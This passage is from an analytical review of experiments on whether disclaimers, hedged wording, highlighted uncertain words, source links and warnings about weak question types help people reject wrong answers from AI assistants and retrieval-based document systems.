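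|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | 66% | 71% | 56% | 44% | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| Jars, any move towards the advice | 91% | 91% | 85% | 78% | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Jars, more than halfway | 80% | 74% | 61% | 53% | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Jars, nearly all the way | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% | 1.45 | 1.91 |

The LSAT result is the best behavioural evidence in favour of a general disclaimer. People adopted less of the wrong advice and, if anything, more of the right advice, and the rise in the ratio was statistically significant (p = .04). The three rises for the jars were not significant. By the strictest definition, the disclaimer did significantly reduce adoption of bad advice, but adoption of good advice fell by a similar number of points.

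The LSAT figure is tentative because it comes from two questions and roughly 170 usable answers per group. Neither of its two parts was clearly significant alone. The researchers also tested four ratios for the disclaimer, and four independent tests of a useless disclaimer would produce at least one p-value below .05 about 19% of the time.

The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the final answers. Across all groups, LSAT accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it, with no significant difference between the control group and any other. This is partly because most people had started with a wrong answer of their own, so those who rejected wrong advice were often still wrong. The problem is worse for people who ask a document assistant a question, because they usually have no answer to fall back on.

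If people treated the 68 right and 32 wrong answers in the toy set as the control group treated the LSAT advice, they would follow about 18 of the wrong ones. With the disclaimer, they would follow about 14. The imperfect gate described earlier withholds 17 wrong answers, about 10 of which people would have followed. So even if the LSAT effect is real and carries over, the disclaimer prevents fewer than half as many mistakes as the gate, though the gate also withholds 8 right answers.

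### Warnings given once, before a long task

Many products show a notice only at the start. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with a similar setup. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. For 60 pictures, a simulated AI suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong only for the ten pictures with one particular mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI, so that the researchers could see whether they had picked up its bias.

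In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can make biased or erroneous recommendations. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but received no AI advice.

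The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Information before the task | Errors with AI advice | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 29% | 19% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
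| Second | None | 30% | 28% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third | None | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | General warning, no AI advice | 4% (worked alone) | 6% |

The second experiment is strong evidence that a warning helps. The warning reduced errors by nearly half, and the overall difference between the groups was significant (p = .005). In the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was advising. People who had read it still made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people who worked alone.

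Vicente and Matute see a remaining benefit of the warning in the last phase of the third experiment, where the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI advice, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other (15% against 24% errors), so these comparisons don't establish that the warning helped. The claim from the first experiment that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy has the same weakness, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly either.

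The second and third experiments used the same warning and task, so their results can reasonably be combined. Weighted by group size, the error rate with AI advice was about 24% for people who were warned and 32% for people who weren't. This suggests a modest benefit, smaller than in the second experiment alone.

In the first experiment, the groups did equally well on pictures where the AI was right, so the warning had no visible downside. This is not very reassuring, though, because people could classify nearly all of those pictures without help and would have got them right even if they ignored the AI's correct advice. Someone asking about an unfamiliar contract or medicine would not get the right answer if they ignored correct advice.

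The warning did seem to have a downside in another set of experiments, reported in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025). The four small experiments had 131 participants in total. Participants sorted 216 images, either into two types of geometric form or into real and AI-generated pictures. They did this once alone and again on another day with advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell in steps to 45% and then recovered. One group read instructions to use the AI's classifications. The other group's instructions also said to remain cautious, and that human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors.

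The cautious instruction hardly changed how often people switched their answers to match the advice. People who had at first judged an image correctly switched to wrong advice in 34.3% of cases with the instruction and 34.8% without it. Those who had at first judged incorrectly switched to right advice in 74.4% of cases with it and 74.1% without. The rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice, a ratio like Bo and colleagues' R, was 2.17 with the instruction and 2.13 without.

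Peters and Scharlau's main measure was d′, which shows how well someone tells two categories apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

How well a person tells two categories apart is measured by d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of one category that the person labels correctly, F is the share of the other category that they mistake for it, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Right advice raised d′ by 1.5 in the neutral group and 1.4 in the cautious group, a small but credible difference. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.68 and 0.64, a difference that could easily be chance. Caution therefore reduced the benefit of good advice and gave little protection against bad advice. Only one of the four experiments pointed to an overall benefit from caution.

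The neutral group also read that the AI could make some errors, so the study compared a stronger warning with a weaker one. Peters and Scharlau still see a parallel with chatbot disclaimers, in which users are also warned to be careful but not told when.

### Spotting a falsehood and being influenced by it

The most favourable evidence on fluent written answers comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). They showed 419 people 18 general questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six an obvious one. In one example, the true answer gives a colour as white, the subtle fabrication changes it to pale violet, and the obvious one changes it to neon green and adds that space agencies guard the secret.

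About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Answers | Rating without warning | Rating with warning | Recognised as false without warning | Recognised as false with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
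| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

Both falls in the ratings of false answers were significant, and the ratings of true answers did not change significantly, which is what a designer would hope for. The effect was small, though: people without the warning recognised about 4.4 of the 12 false answers on average, and people with it recognised about 5.3. Even with a warning on every answer, they missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications, which are probably closer to a RAG system's errors than obvious fabrications like the neon green example are.

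The researchers also asked participants to judge accuracy, a prompt that someone looking up a deadline doesn't get. The rating task may have made the warning more relevant than in normal use, or it may have made both groups attentive and hidden part of the warning's effect. Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. The warning led them to dislike false answers more often but had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared them.

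Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, measured an article's influence on readers without asking them to judge the text. Their first experiment divided 603 Americans into six groups. Most groups read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for "trickle-down economics", the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about the economics and answered separate questions about their trust in AI-generated information.

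The article influenced people's views, and the disclaimer did not detectably reduce that influence (p = .64). In a Bayesian test, the data were 5.8 times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as under the researchers' model of an effect, which is moderate evidence that it had none.

The disclaimer did not significantly change people's trust in AI either, but the evidence of no effect is weaker here, because the data were only 1.6 times as likely under no effect as under an effect.

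Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining why AI systems produce bias and falsehoods. The passage lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not detectably reduce the article's influence. A second experiment, with 620 people and a longer passage, had the same outcome, although the fall in influence came closer to significance (p = .07). A survey showing that users have become more sceptical of a chatbot therefore doesn't establish that they have stopped absorbing its errors.

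Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who doubted the article may not have known enough economics to see what was wrong with it. In their second experiment, a correction that criticised the article's claims did reduce its influence. Their test differs from a question-and-answer system because the article was meant to persuade rather than to answer a question, and participants had nothing at stake in getting the economics right.

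### Medical students and ambiguous cases

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) is the most direct test of how ChatGPT's disclaimer affects decisions. In the study, 186 fourth-year medical students read three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could change their mind. About half of the students saw a prominent copy of the disclaimer with the feedback.

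Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. This is weaker evidence that the warning failed than the paper's title suggests, because the estimated odds ratio of 1.09 has a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. For a student with a 15.3% chance of changing their diagnosis without the warning, that interval corresponds to a chance between about 8% and 32% with it, so the experiment can't rule out that the warning halves or doubles the influence of the advice.

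The students also took little advice to begin with. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, about half the average of 0.30 in earlier advice-taking research. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a warning could not lower it further. A warning might do more for people who accept most of what a chatbot writes.

The larger limitation is that none of the advice was clearly wrong. The researchers deliberately wrote each case to show signs of both diagnoses, so a student could not make a mistake by following the advice or catch an error by refusing it. The experiment tests whether the disclaimer makes people take less advice, but it does not directly test whether the disclaimer helps them reject wrong answers.

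Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not see it. The difference fell just short of significance (p = .059), but the warning might have made some students engage more with the advice without changing their decision.

### What people say about trust and second opinions

Some studies asked people only for their opinions or intentions, which are weaker evidence about behaviour. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people in Germany a fixed conversation between a user and an invented chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality.

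The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. They rated it slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. People's existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more. All the information in the conversation was correct, so the study didn't test whether the disclaimer would help against an error. If anything, a designer would want ratings of correct information to stay stable.

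When Greussing and colleagues asked participants whether they had read anything about the chatbot's data sources, 55% failed the check, which suggests that many people forget a notice within minutes or never take it in. Excluding those participants still did not produce a significant effect, so poor attention can't fully explain the lack of an effect.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to read 15 invented exchanges with a medical chatbot and say whether they would seek a second opinion. Seven of the chatbot's replies carried a disclaimer, and between 50% and 89% of people said they would seek a second opinion after reading them, depending on the scenario. The share was also nearly 90% for some of the replies without a disclaimer.

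We can learn very little about disclaimers from these figures, because the researchers did not assign them at random. Six of the seven disclaimers were attached to accurate advice, while four of the five inaccurate replies had none. The wording of the disclaimers and the seriousness of the symptoms also varied. In the only inaccurate reply with a disclaimer, the chatbot told the user to ignore worsening heartburn because heartburn is "never dangerous". After reading it, 89% wanted a second opinion, but the absurdity of the advice may explain that better than the disclaimer does. Denecke and Gabarron call the study exploratory.

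### The steps that researchers leave out

A disclaimer works in several steps, from people noticing it to people acting differently, and most experiments record only the last step. This is the main point of a June 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues.

Their table classifies 18 studies of how people use AI advice. It marks all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining whether people verified the advice and two as examining whether they were sceptical of it. The table marks only reliance for the three studies that tested general warnings, by Bo, Kıyak, Spearing and their colleagues. This is slightly too strict, since Spearing and colleagues also measured trust in AI, which is closely related to scepticism. But none of the three recorded whether people tried to check a claim and, if so, whether the check succeeded.

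A disclaimer can fail to change behavior for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose employees follow a document assistant's answers just as often after a warning is added. If they never read the warning, the designer could move it or make it larger. If they read it but didn't doubt the particular answer, making the same sentence more prominent would probably achieve little. If they doubted the answer, opened the linked page and still missed the error, they need better sources or more time.

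A few results offer indirect evidence on the earlier steps. The failed memory checks in the sunscreen study suggest that people often don't take in the message in the first place. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group, so there is little sign that they examined it more closely. They also found the advice less helpful, which is a drawback if it makes people abandon a system that is mostly right.

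Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Their review does not include Nahar and colleagues' experiment or those by Vicente and Matute, which contain much of the favourable evidence. With those studies added, "mixed" is still a fair description, but the evidence is less negative than the review suggests.

### Why the results disagree

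The table compares the experiments that assigned a general warning or a cautious instruction at random.

| Experiment | When people saw the warning | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT | With every piece of advice | Adopting right and wrong advice | Better ratio, no significant gain in accuracy |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | With every piece of advice | Adopting good and bad advice | No significant gain in the ratio |
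| Nahar and colleagues | With every answer | Ratings of accuracy | Small improvement, for false answers only |
| Kıyak and colleagues | With the feedback | Changing a diagnosis | No detectable effect, wide interval |
| Vicente and Matute, second | Once, before the task | Errors when the AI was wrong | Large reduction |
| Vicente and Matute, third | Once, before the task | Errors when the AI was wrong | No significant reduction with AI advice |
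| Peters and Scharlau | Once, before the task | Accuracy with right and wrong advice | No overall benefit |
| Spearing and colleagues | After the article | Agreement with its claims | No detectable effect |
| Greussing and colleagues | Once, before the conversation | Stated trust and credibility | No significant effect |

A warning can prompt people to recheck an answer, but rechecking helps only if it can reveal the error. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so people who reread it had a chance of seeing the flaw in the advice. People estimating from a photograph of a jar had no comparable way to check. The economics article probably required knowledge that readers didn't have. This would explain why results differed between Bo and colleagues' two tasks, which used the same people and the same disclaimer. It doesn't explain Vicente and Matute's third experiment, in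 which people could see the right answer on the screen and still followed the AI.

**Timing.** Warnings shown next to each answer did somewhat better than those shown once. Peters and Scharlau suggest that timing explains why their result differs from earlier work. They cite one study in which a disclaimer before a conversation left people's attitudes unchanged, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed visible reduced overreliance. But Kıyak and colleagues placed their warning with the feedback and detected no effect, while a warning shown once worked well in Vicente and Matute's second experiment. None of the experiments here varied only the timing.

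Both tests of ChatGPT's own disclaimer failed to detect an effect. The warnings with better results were a little more informative. Bo and colleagues' warning gave a reason why the advice might not fit, and Nahar and colleagues' named the kinds of fact that might be wrong. This is weak evidence for writing fuller disclaimers, because Bo and colleagues' warning did not clearly help with the jars, and Vicente and Matute's had quite different results in two nearly identical experiments.

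Opinions about an answer or a system may be easier to change than decisions. Spearing and colleagues lowered trust without detectably lowering influence, and Nahar and colleagues changed accuracy ratings without changing what people shared. But even opinions don't always change, since Greussing and colleagues could not shift stated trust.

Chance probably also explains some of the disagreement. If a general warning has a small real benefit, experiments of this size will sometimes detect it and sometimes miss it. Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments look like an example. A small benefit that is larger when people can check the answer would fit most of the results in the table, but there are too few experiments to confirm it.

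### Live systems and repeated use

None of these studies used a live RAG system. The researchers showed participants answers, articles or labels prepared in advance, so nobody could ask a follow-up question. Bo and colleagues also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people who read the reminder to verify the advice could only reconsider it.

The experiments therefore did not test what happens when people can check an answer against its linked sources, as GOV.UK Chat encourages its users to do. Working links might make a disclaimer more effective, because readers could act on it by checking, or less effective, if readers trust an answer because its sources are official. Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied how people treat systems that answer on an organisation's behalf, where users may reasonably assume that the organisation stands behind the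 answers.

The experiments also provide little evidence about habituation. Nahar and colleagues' participants saw the warning 18 times in about 15 minutes, and Bo and colleagues' participants saw a disclaimer four times. Peters and Scharlau's participants received 216 pieces of advice and Vicente and Matute's received 60, but both groups read the caution only at the start. An employee who asks 20 questions a day would see a fixed disclaimer more often on the first day than anyone in these experiments did.

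Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their disclaimer might stop working over time as people learn to ignore it. They expect disclaimers to be most useful for new users or for tools that people use only occasionally. To test whether the effect fades, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and record how often they open the sources and how often they act on a wrong answer.

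## Whether cues tied to the answer work better

A specific cue, such as a hedge in one answer, a highlighted phrase or a source link, could in principle show people which answer to check, which a general disclaimer can't do. Whether it does depends on where the cue appears and what people do once they notice it.

### Answers that begin with "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resource, including web searches. Most also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from real Copilot responses so that half were wrong. One group saw the responses without hedges. In two other groups, half of the responses opened with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally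 ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the system, from 81% to 75%, and significantly raised the share of correct final answers, from 64% to 73%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 78% and accuracy 68%, and neither differed significantly from the group without hedges. A group with no AI reached 74% accuracy, so first-person hedges only brought people back to about where they would have been without the system, which was wrong half the time.

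The table shows separately how often people followed right and wrong answers. It comes from an exploratory analysis within the two groups that saw hedges.

| Wording | Right answers, no hedge | Right answers, hedge | Wrong answers, no hedge | Wrong answers, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced overreliance more than they reduced the use of right answers, but the impersonal hedge reduced the use of right answers much more than the first-person hedge did. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has the stronger effect. The evidence for this is weak, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, lowering agreement by 14 points compared with 6 for the first-person hedge.

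The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. In the first-person group, people were right on 76% of questions with a hedged response and 74% of those with an unhedged one, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges. These estimates come from separate statistical models and can only be compared roughly, but they suggest that the hedges made people more careful on all questions, much as a good general warning would. The experiment is therefore better evidence that expressed doubt can make people look things up than that people benefit from knowing which answer to doubt.

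### What a badly placed hedge costs

A cue can show people where the errors are only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose the system hedges 32 answers in the toy set of 68 right and 32 wrong, but hedges wrong answers no more often than right ones. If each hedge has the effect of the impersonal wording above, people become 15.2 percentage points less likely to follow a hedged answer that is wrong and 11.7 points less likely to follow one that is right.

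| Where the 32 hedges fall | Fewer wrong answers followed | Fewer right answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| All on wrong answers | 4.9 | 0 |
| 24 on wrong answers, 8 on right | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| At random (about 10 on wrong, 22 on right) | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 on wrong answers, 28 on right | 0.6 | 3.3 |

In the last row, people reject more than five right answers for every wrong one they avoid. The hedges therefore help only if following a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as following a right one does good.

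More generally, let h_w and h_r be the shares of wrong and right answers that carry a hedge, and let d_w and d_r be the amounts by which a hedge reduces the chance that people follow them. With W wrong and R right answers, and c for the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, hedging pays if

h_w / h_r > (R · d_r) / (c · W · d_w)

In the toy set, with c = 1, the right-hand side is 1.6 for the impersonal hedge, so it has to be 1.6 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones to be worth using. For the first-person hedge the figure is 0.8, so it would be worth using even if placed at random.

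The requirement becomes much stricter as the system improves. If 90 answers are right and 10 wrong, the impersonal hedge has to be about 7 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, and the first-person hedge about 3 times. Kim and colleagues' system was wrong half the time, so doubting its answers was unusually likely to help. A hedge that helped their participants could do more harm than good in a system that is rarely wrong.

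### Whether models hedge in the right places

Without prompting, models seem to be poor at deciding when to hedge. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared the confidence models expressed in words with an internal measure of their uncertainty. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, models often gave highly decisive answers even when very uncertain, and scored no better than if their level of decisiveness had been random. Telling them to express uncertainty helped, but did not make their hedging reliable. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier findings that models writing in English are less accurate when they express certainty. Both papers predate the current models, so a designer should test a new model's hedging before relying on it.

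Matching hedges to the model's uncertainty can still leave wrong answers unhedged, because the model may be confident when it repeats a false passage.

Software can instead add the hedge, using the same signals as a gate. The imperfect gate from the first toy example flags 17 of the 32 wrong answers and 8 of the 68 right ones, so it flags wrong answers at 4.5 times the rate of right ones. If the system hedged those 25 answers in impersonal wording, people would follow about 2.6 fewer wrong answers and 0.9 fewer right ones, but they would still follow most of the wrong ones. People would otherwise follow 67% of the 17 flagged wrong answers, so if the system declined all 25, they would follow about 11 fewer wrong answers and nearly 8 fewer right ones.

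### Highlighted words and missing conclusions

Bo and colleagues, whose disclaimer improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people adopted on LSAT questions, also tested two more elaborate measures. One group saw low-probability words in the model's output highlighted in red or pink, with a key explaining that the colours marked uncertain text. Another saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the conclusion themselves. This second measure tests whether extra effort makes people more discerning, but it isn't a cue to errors, because it applied to every piece of advice.

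| LSAT questions | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both significantly reduced the adoption of wrong advice, by more than the disclaimer did. People also adopted less of the right advice, but these falls were not significant, so their size is uncertain. The ratio rose with both measures, though not significantly (p = .2 for highlighting and .09 for leaving out the answer). If the measured effects are accurate, highlighting in the toy set would stop people from following about 6 wrong answers and 10 right ones.

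The disclaimer had a ratio of 1.62, barely above the 1.54 for leaving out the answer. Only the disclaimer's ratio was statistically significant, but that is no reason to think the disclaimer works better.

On the jar estimates, leaving out the answer cut the share of good advice that had any influence from 91% to 67%, probably because people had to do the last calculation themselves and some did not bother. It also nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. With highlighting, people adopted 30% of good advice almost completely, compared with 47% for plain advice.

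Highlighting may have failed to improve judgement because it marked uncertainty about wording rather than about facts. A model can give a word a low probability because several other words would fit equally well, and it can give a false date a high probability. So wrong advice may not contain more highlighting than right advice. People also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the same advice without highlighting.

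### Explanations and contradictions

RAG systems usually add supporting details and links to their answers, either of which could help a reader notice an error. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two options, with help from an invented assistant that was right half the time. They could click on the assistant's sources but were asked not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often their final answer agreed with the assistant's.

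| Response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong ones than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful cue should.

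For most RAG systems, the relevant comparison is between explained answers with and without sources, and there the benefit is smaller. Adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 6 points and raised agreement with right ones by 2. In the toy set, people would follow about two fewer wrong answers and one more right one.

An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. One response included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations (p = .002).

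This is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. They occurred in the wrong explanations for three of the twelve questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less believable for other reasons. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment also can't show how many right answers people would reject over a contradiction about a minor detail. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. Unlike highlighting improbable words, this would point to a problem the reader can confirm.

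### Sources that do not support the answer

The sources in the 2025 experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the answer was wrong. Participants who opened a source could therefore find that it contradicted the answer, and 45 wrote that they had rejected answers for this reason. A RAG system's links offer less protection when they lead to a false passage or the wrong page.

The presence of a link is a poor sign of whether an answer is right. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, nearly all the wrong answers to questions that the collection covered came with sources. Yet people seem to treat links as a sign of quality. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some people got citations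 from a web search on the answer, while others got random citations taken from other participants' questions.

Ding and colleagues report that citations significantly raised trust in answers, and that five citations raised it no more than one did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, but still more than no citations. Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them, so most irrelevant citations went unnoticed. Trust was lower for the answers they did check, though people may have checked because they were already suspicious.

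This experiment measured trust, not what people did with wrong answers. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, the two moved in opposite directions. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources lowered agreement from 78% to 68% but raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Ding and colleagues' results make it likely that bad citations increase overreliance, but an experiment would need to pair wrong answers with irrelevant links and record people's decisions to settle this.

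An answer can appeal to "official guidance" without linking to it, which gives readers a reason to believe the answer but no way to check it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed records of real conversations with chatbots. Among about 369,000 answers that received a relevant reply from the user, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.3% contained a written-out web address. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the software that detected such appeals was right only about two thirds of the time in a small check, and the records had lost some of the links that users saw.

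### Which answers people check

Links help only if people open them, preferably when the answer is wrong. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. People were about as likely to click on sources for right answers (27%) as for wrong ones (25%). When they clicked on a source for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right one 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't click. Part of that gap may arise because careful people are more likely both to click and to answer correctly anyway. Even after opening a mostly reliable source, people still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

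Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded checking more fully, using a browser extension that logged the pages people visited. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose answers were wrong half the time. Participants could consult anything they liked. Eighty-two looked at ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more in general checked less.

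The chatbot always linked to its sources, but those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited. A search button next to the chatbot made it easy to look elsewhere. Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict more accurate answers. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so checking was harder than for a question that one page of a staff handbook can answer.

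Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants saw neutral answers, and half saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an enthusiastic opening and an offer of further help. The warm tone did not change how much people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = .03). The researchers stress this result, but the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance (p = .057). The warm tone appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, and it may simply make people more likely to agree with either.

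Hedges may lead users to check hedged answers more often than others. In Biswas and Lin's records, users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation after an answer that expressed uncertainty. The ratio of such requests to replies that simply moved on was 10% higher than after other answers, after adjusting for differences such as topic and model. The records can't show whether users opened a source or whether the hedged answers were wrong. In the 2024 experiment, where the hedges were random, people who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

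### Warnings about kinds of question

A designer who can't tell which individual answers are wrong may still know where the system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings based on such knowledge. Their 225 participants each classified 30 items in tasks that involved detecting fake reviews, identifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, and some had help from an AI described to them as 90% accurate. Others had the same help and, on ten of the items, also saw a note giving the AI's accuracy on that type of item. Those ten items came from two types on which the AI did much worse than usual.

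The notes could improve accuracy in two ways. They helped people correct the AI on items with a note, and people also relied on the AI more for items without one. A general disclaimer can't produce the second effect, because no answer stands out as safer when every answer carries a warning. The notes didn't significantly affect how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

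The benefits varied between tasks, depending on whether people could already see the AI's mistakes and whether they could supply a better answer once they knew of one. Each group had only 25 people, and none of the tasks involved a language model or retrieved documents. Someone who learns that a document assistant often misreads tables still has to find and read the table to correct its answer.

A designer could find a RAG system's weak spots by sorting held-out questions by type and counting the errors in each. Suppose 20 of the questions in the toy set depend on tables, and the system gets 12 of them wrong. A note on those answers would appear on 12 of the 32 wrong answers and 8 of the 68 right ones, so a wrong answer would be about three times as likely as a right one to carry it. The note would be a useful cue that needs no confidence score from the model, although it would miss the other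 20 errors.

Cabrera and colleagues advise keeping such notes short, having them tell people what to do, and saving them for common or serious failures so that people don't start to tune them out. The notes also have to be updated when the system changes. If a new model reads tables well, an old note warning about table errors will mostly discourage people from using right answers.
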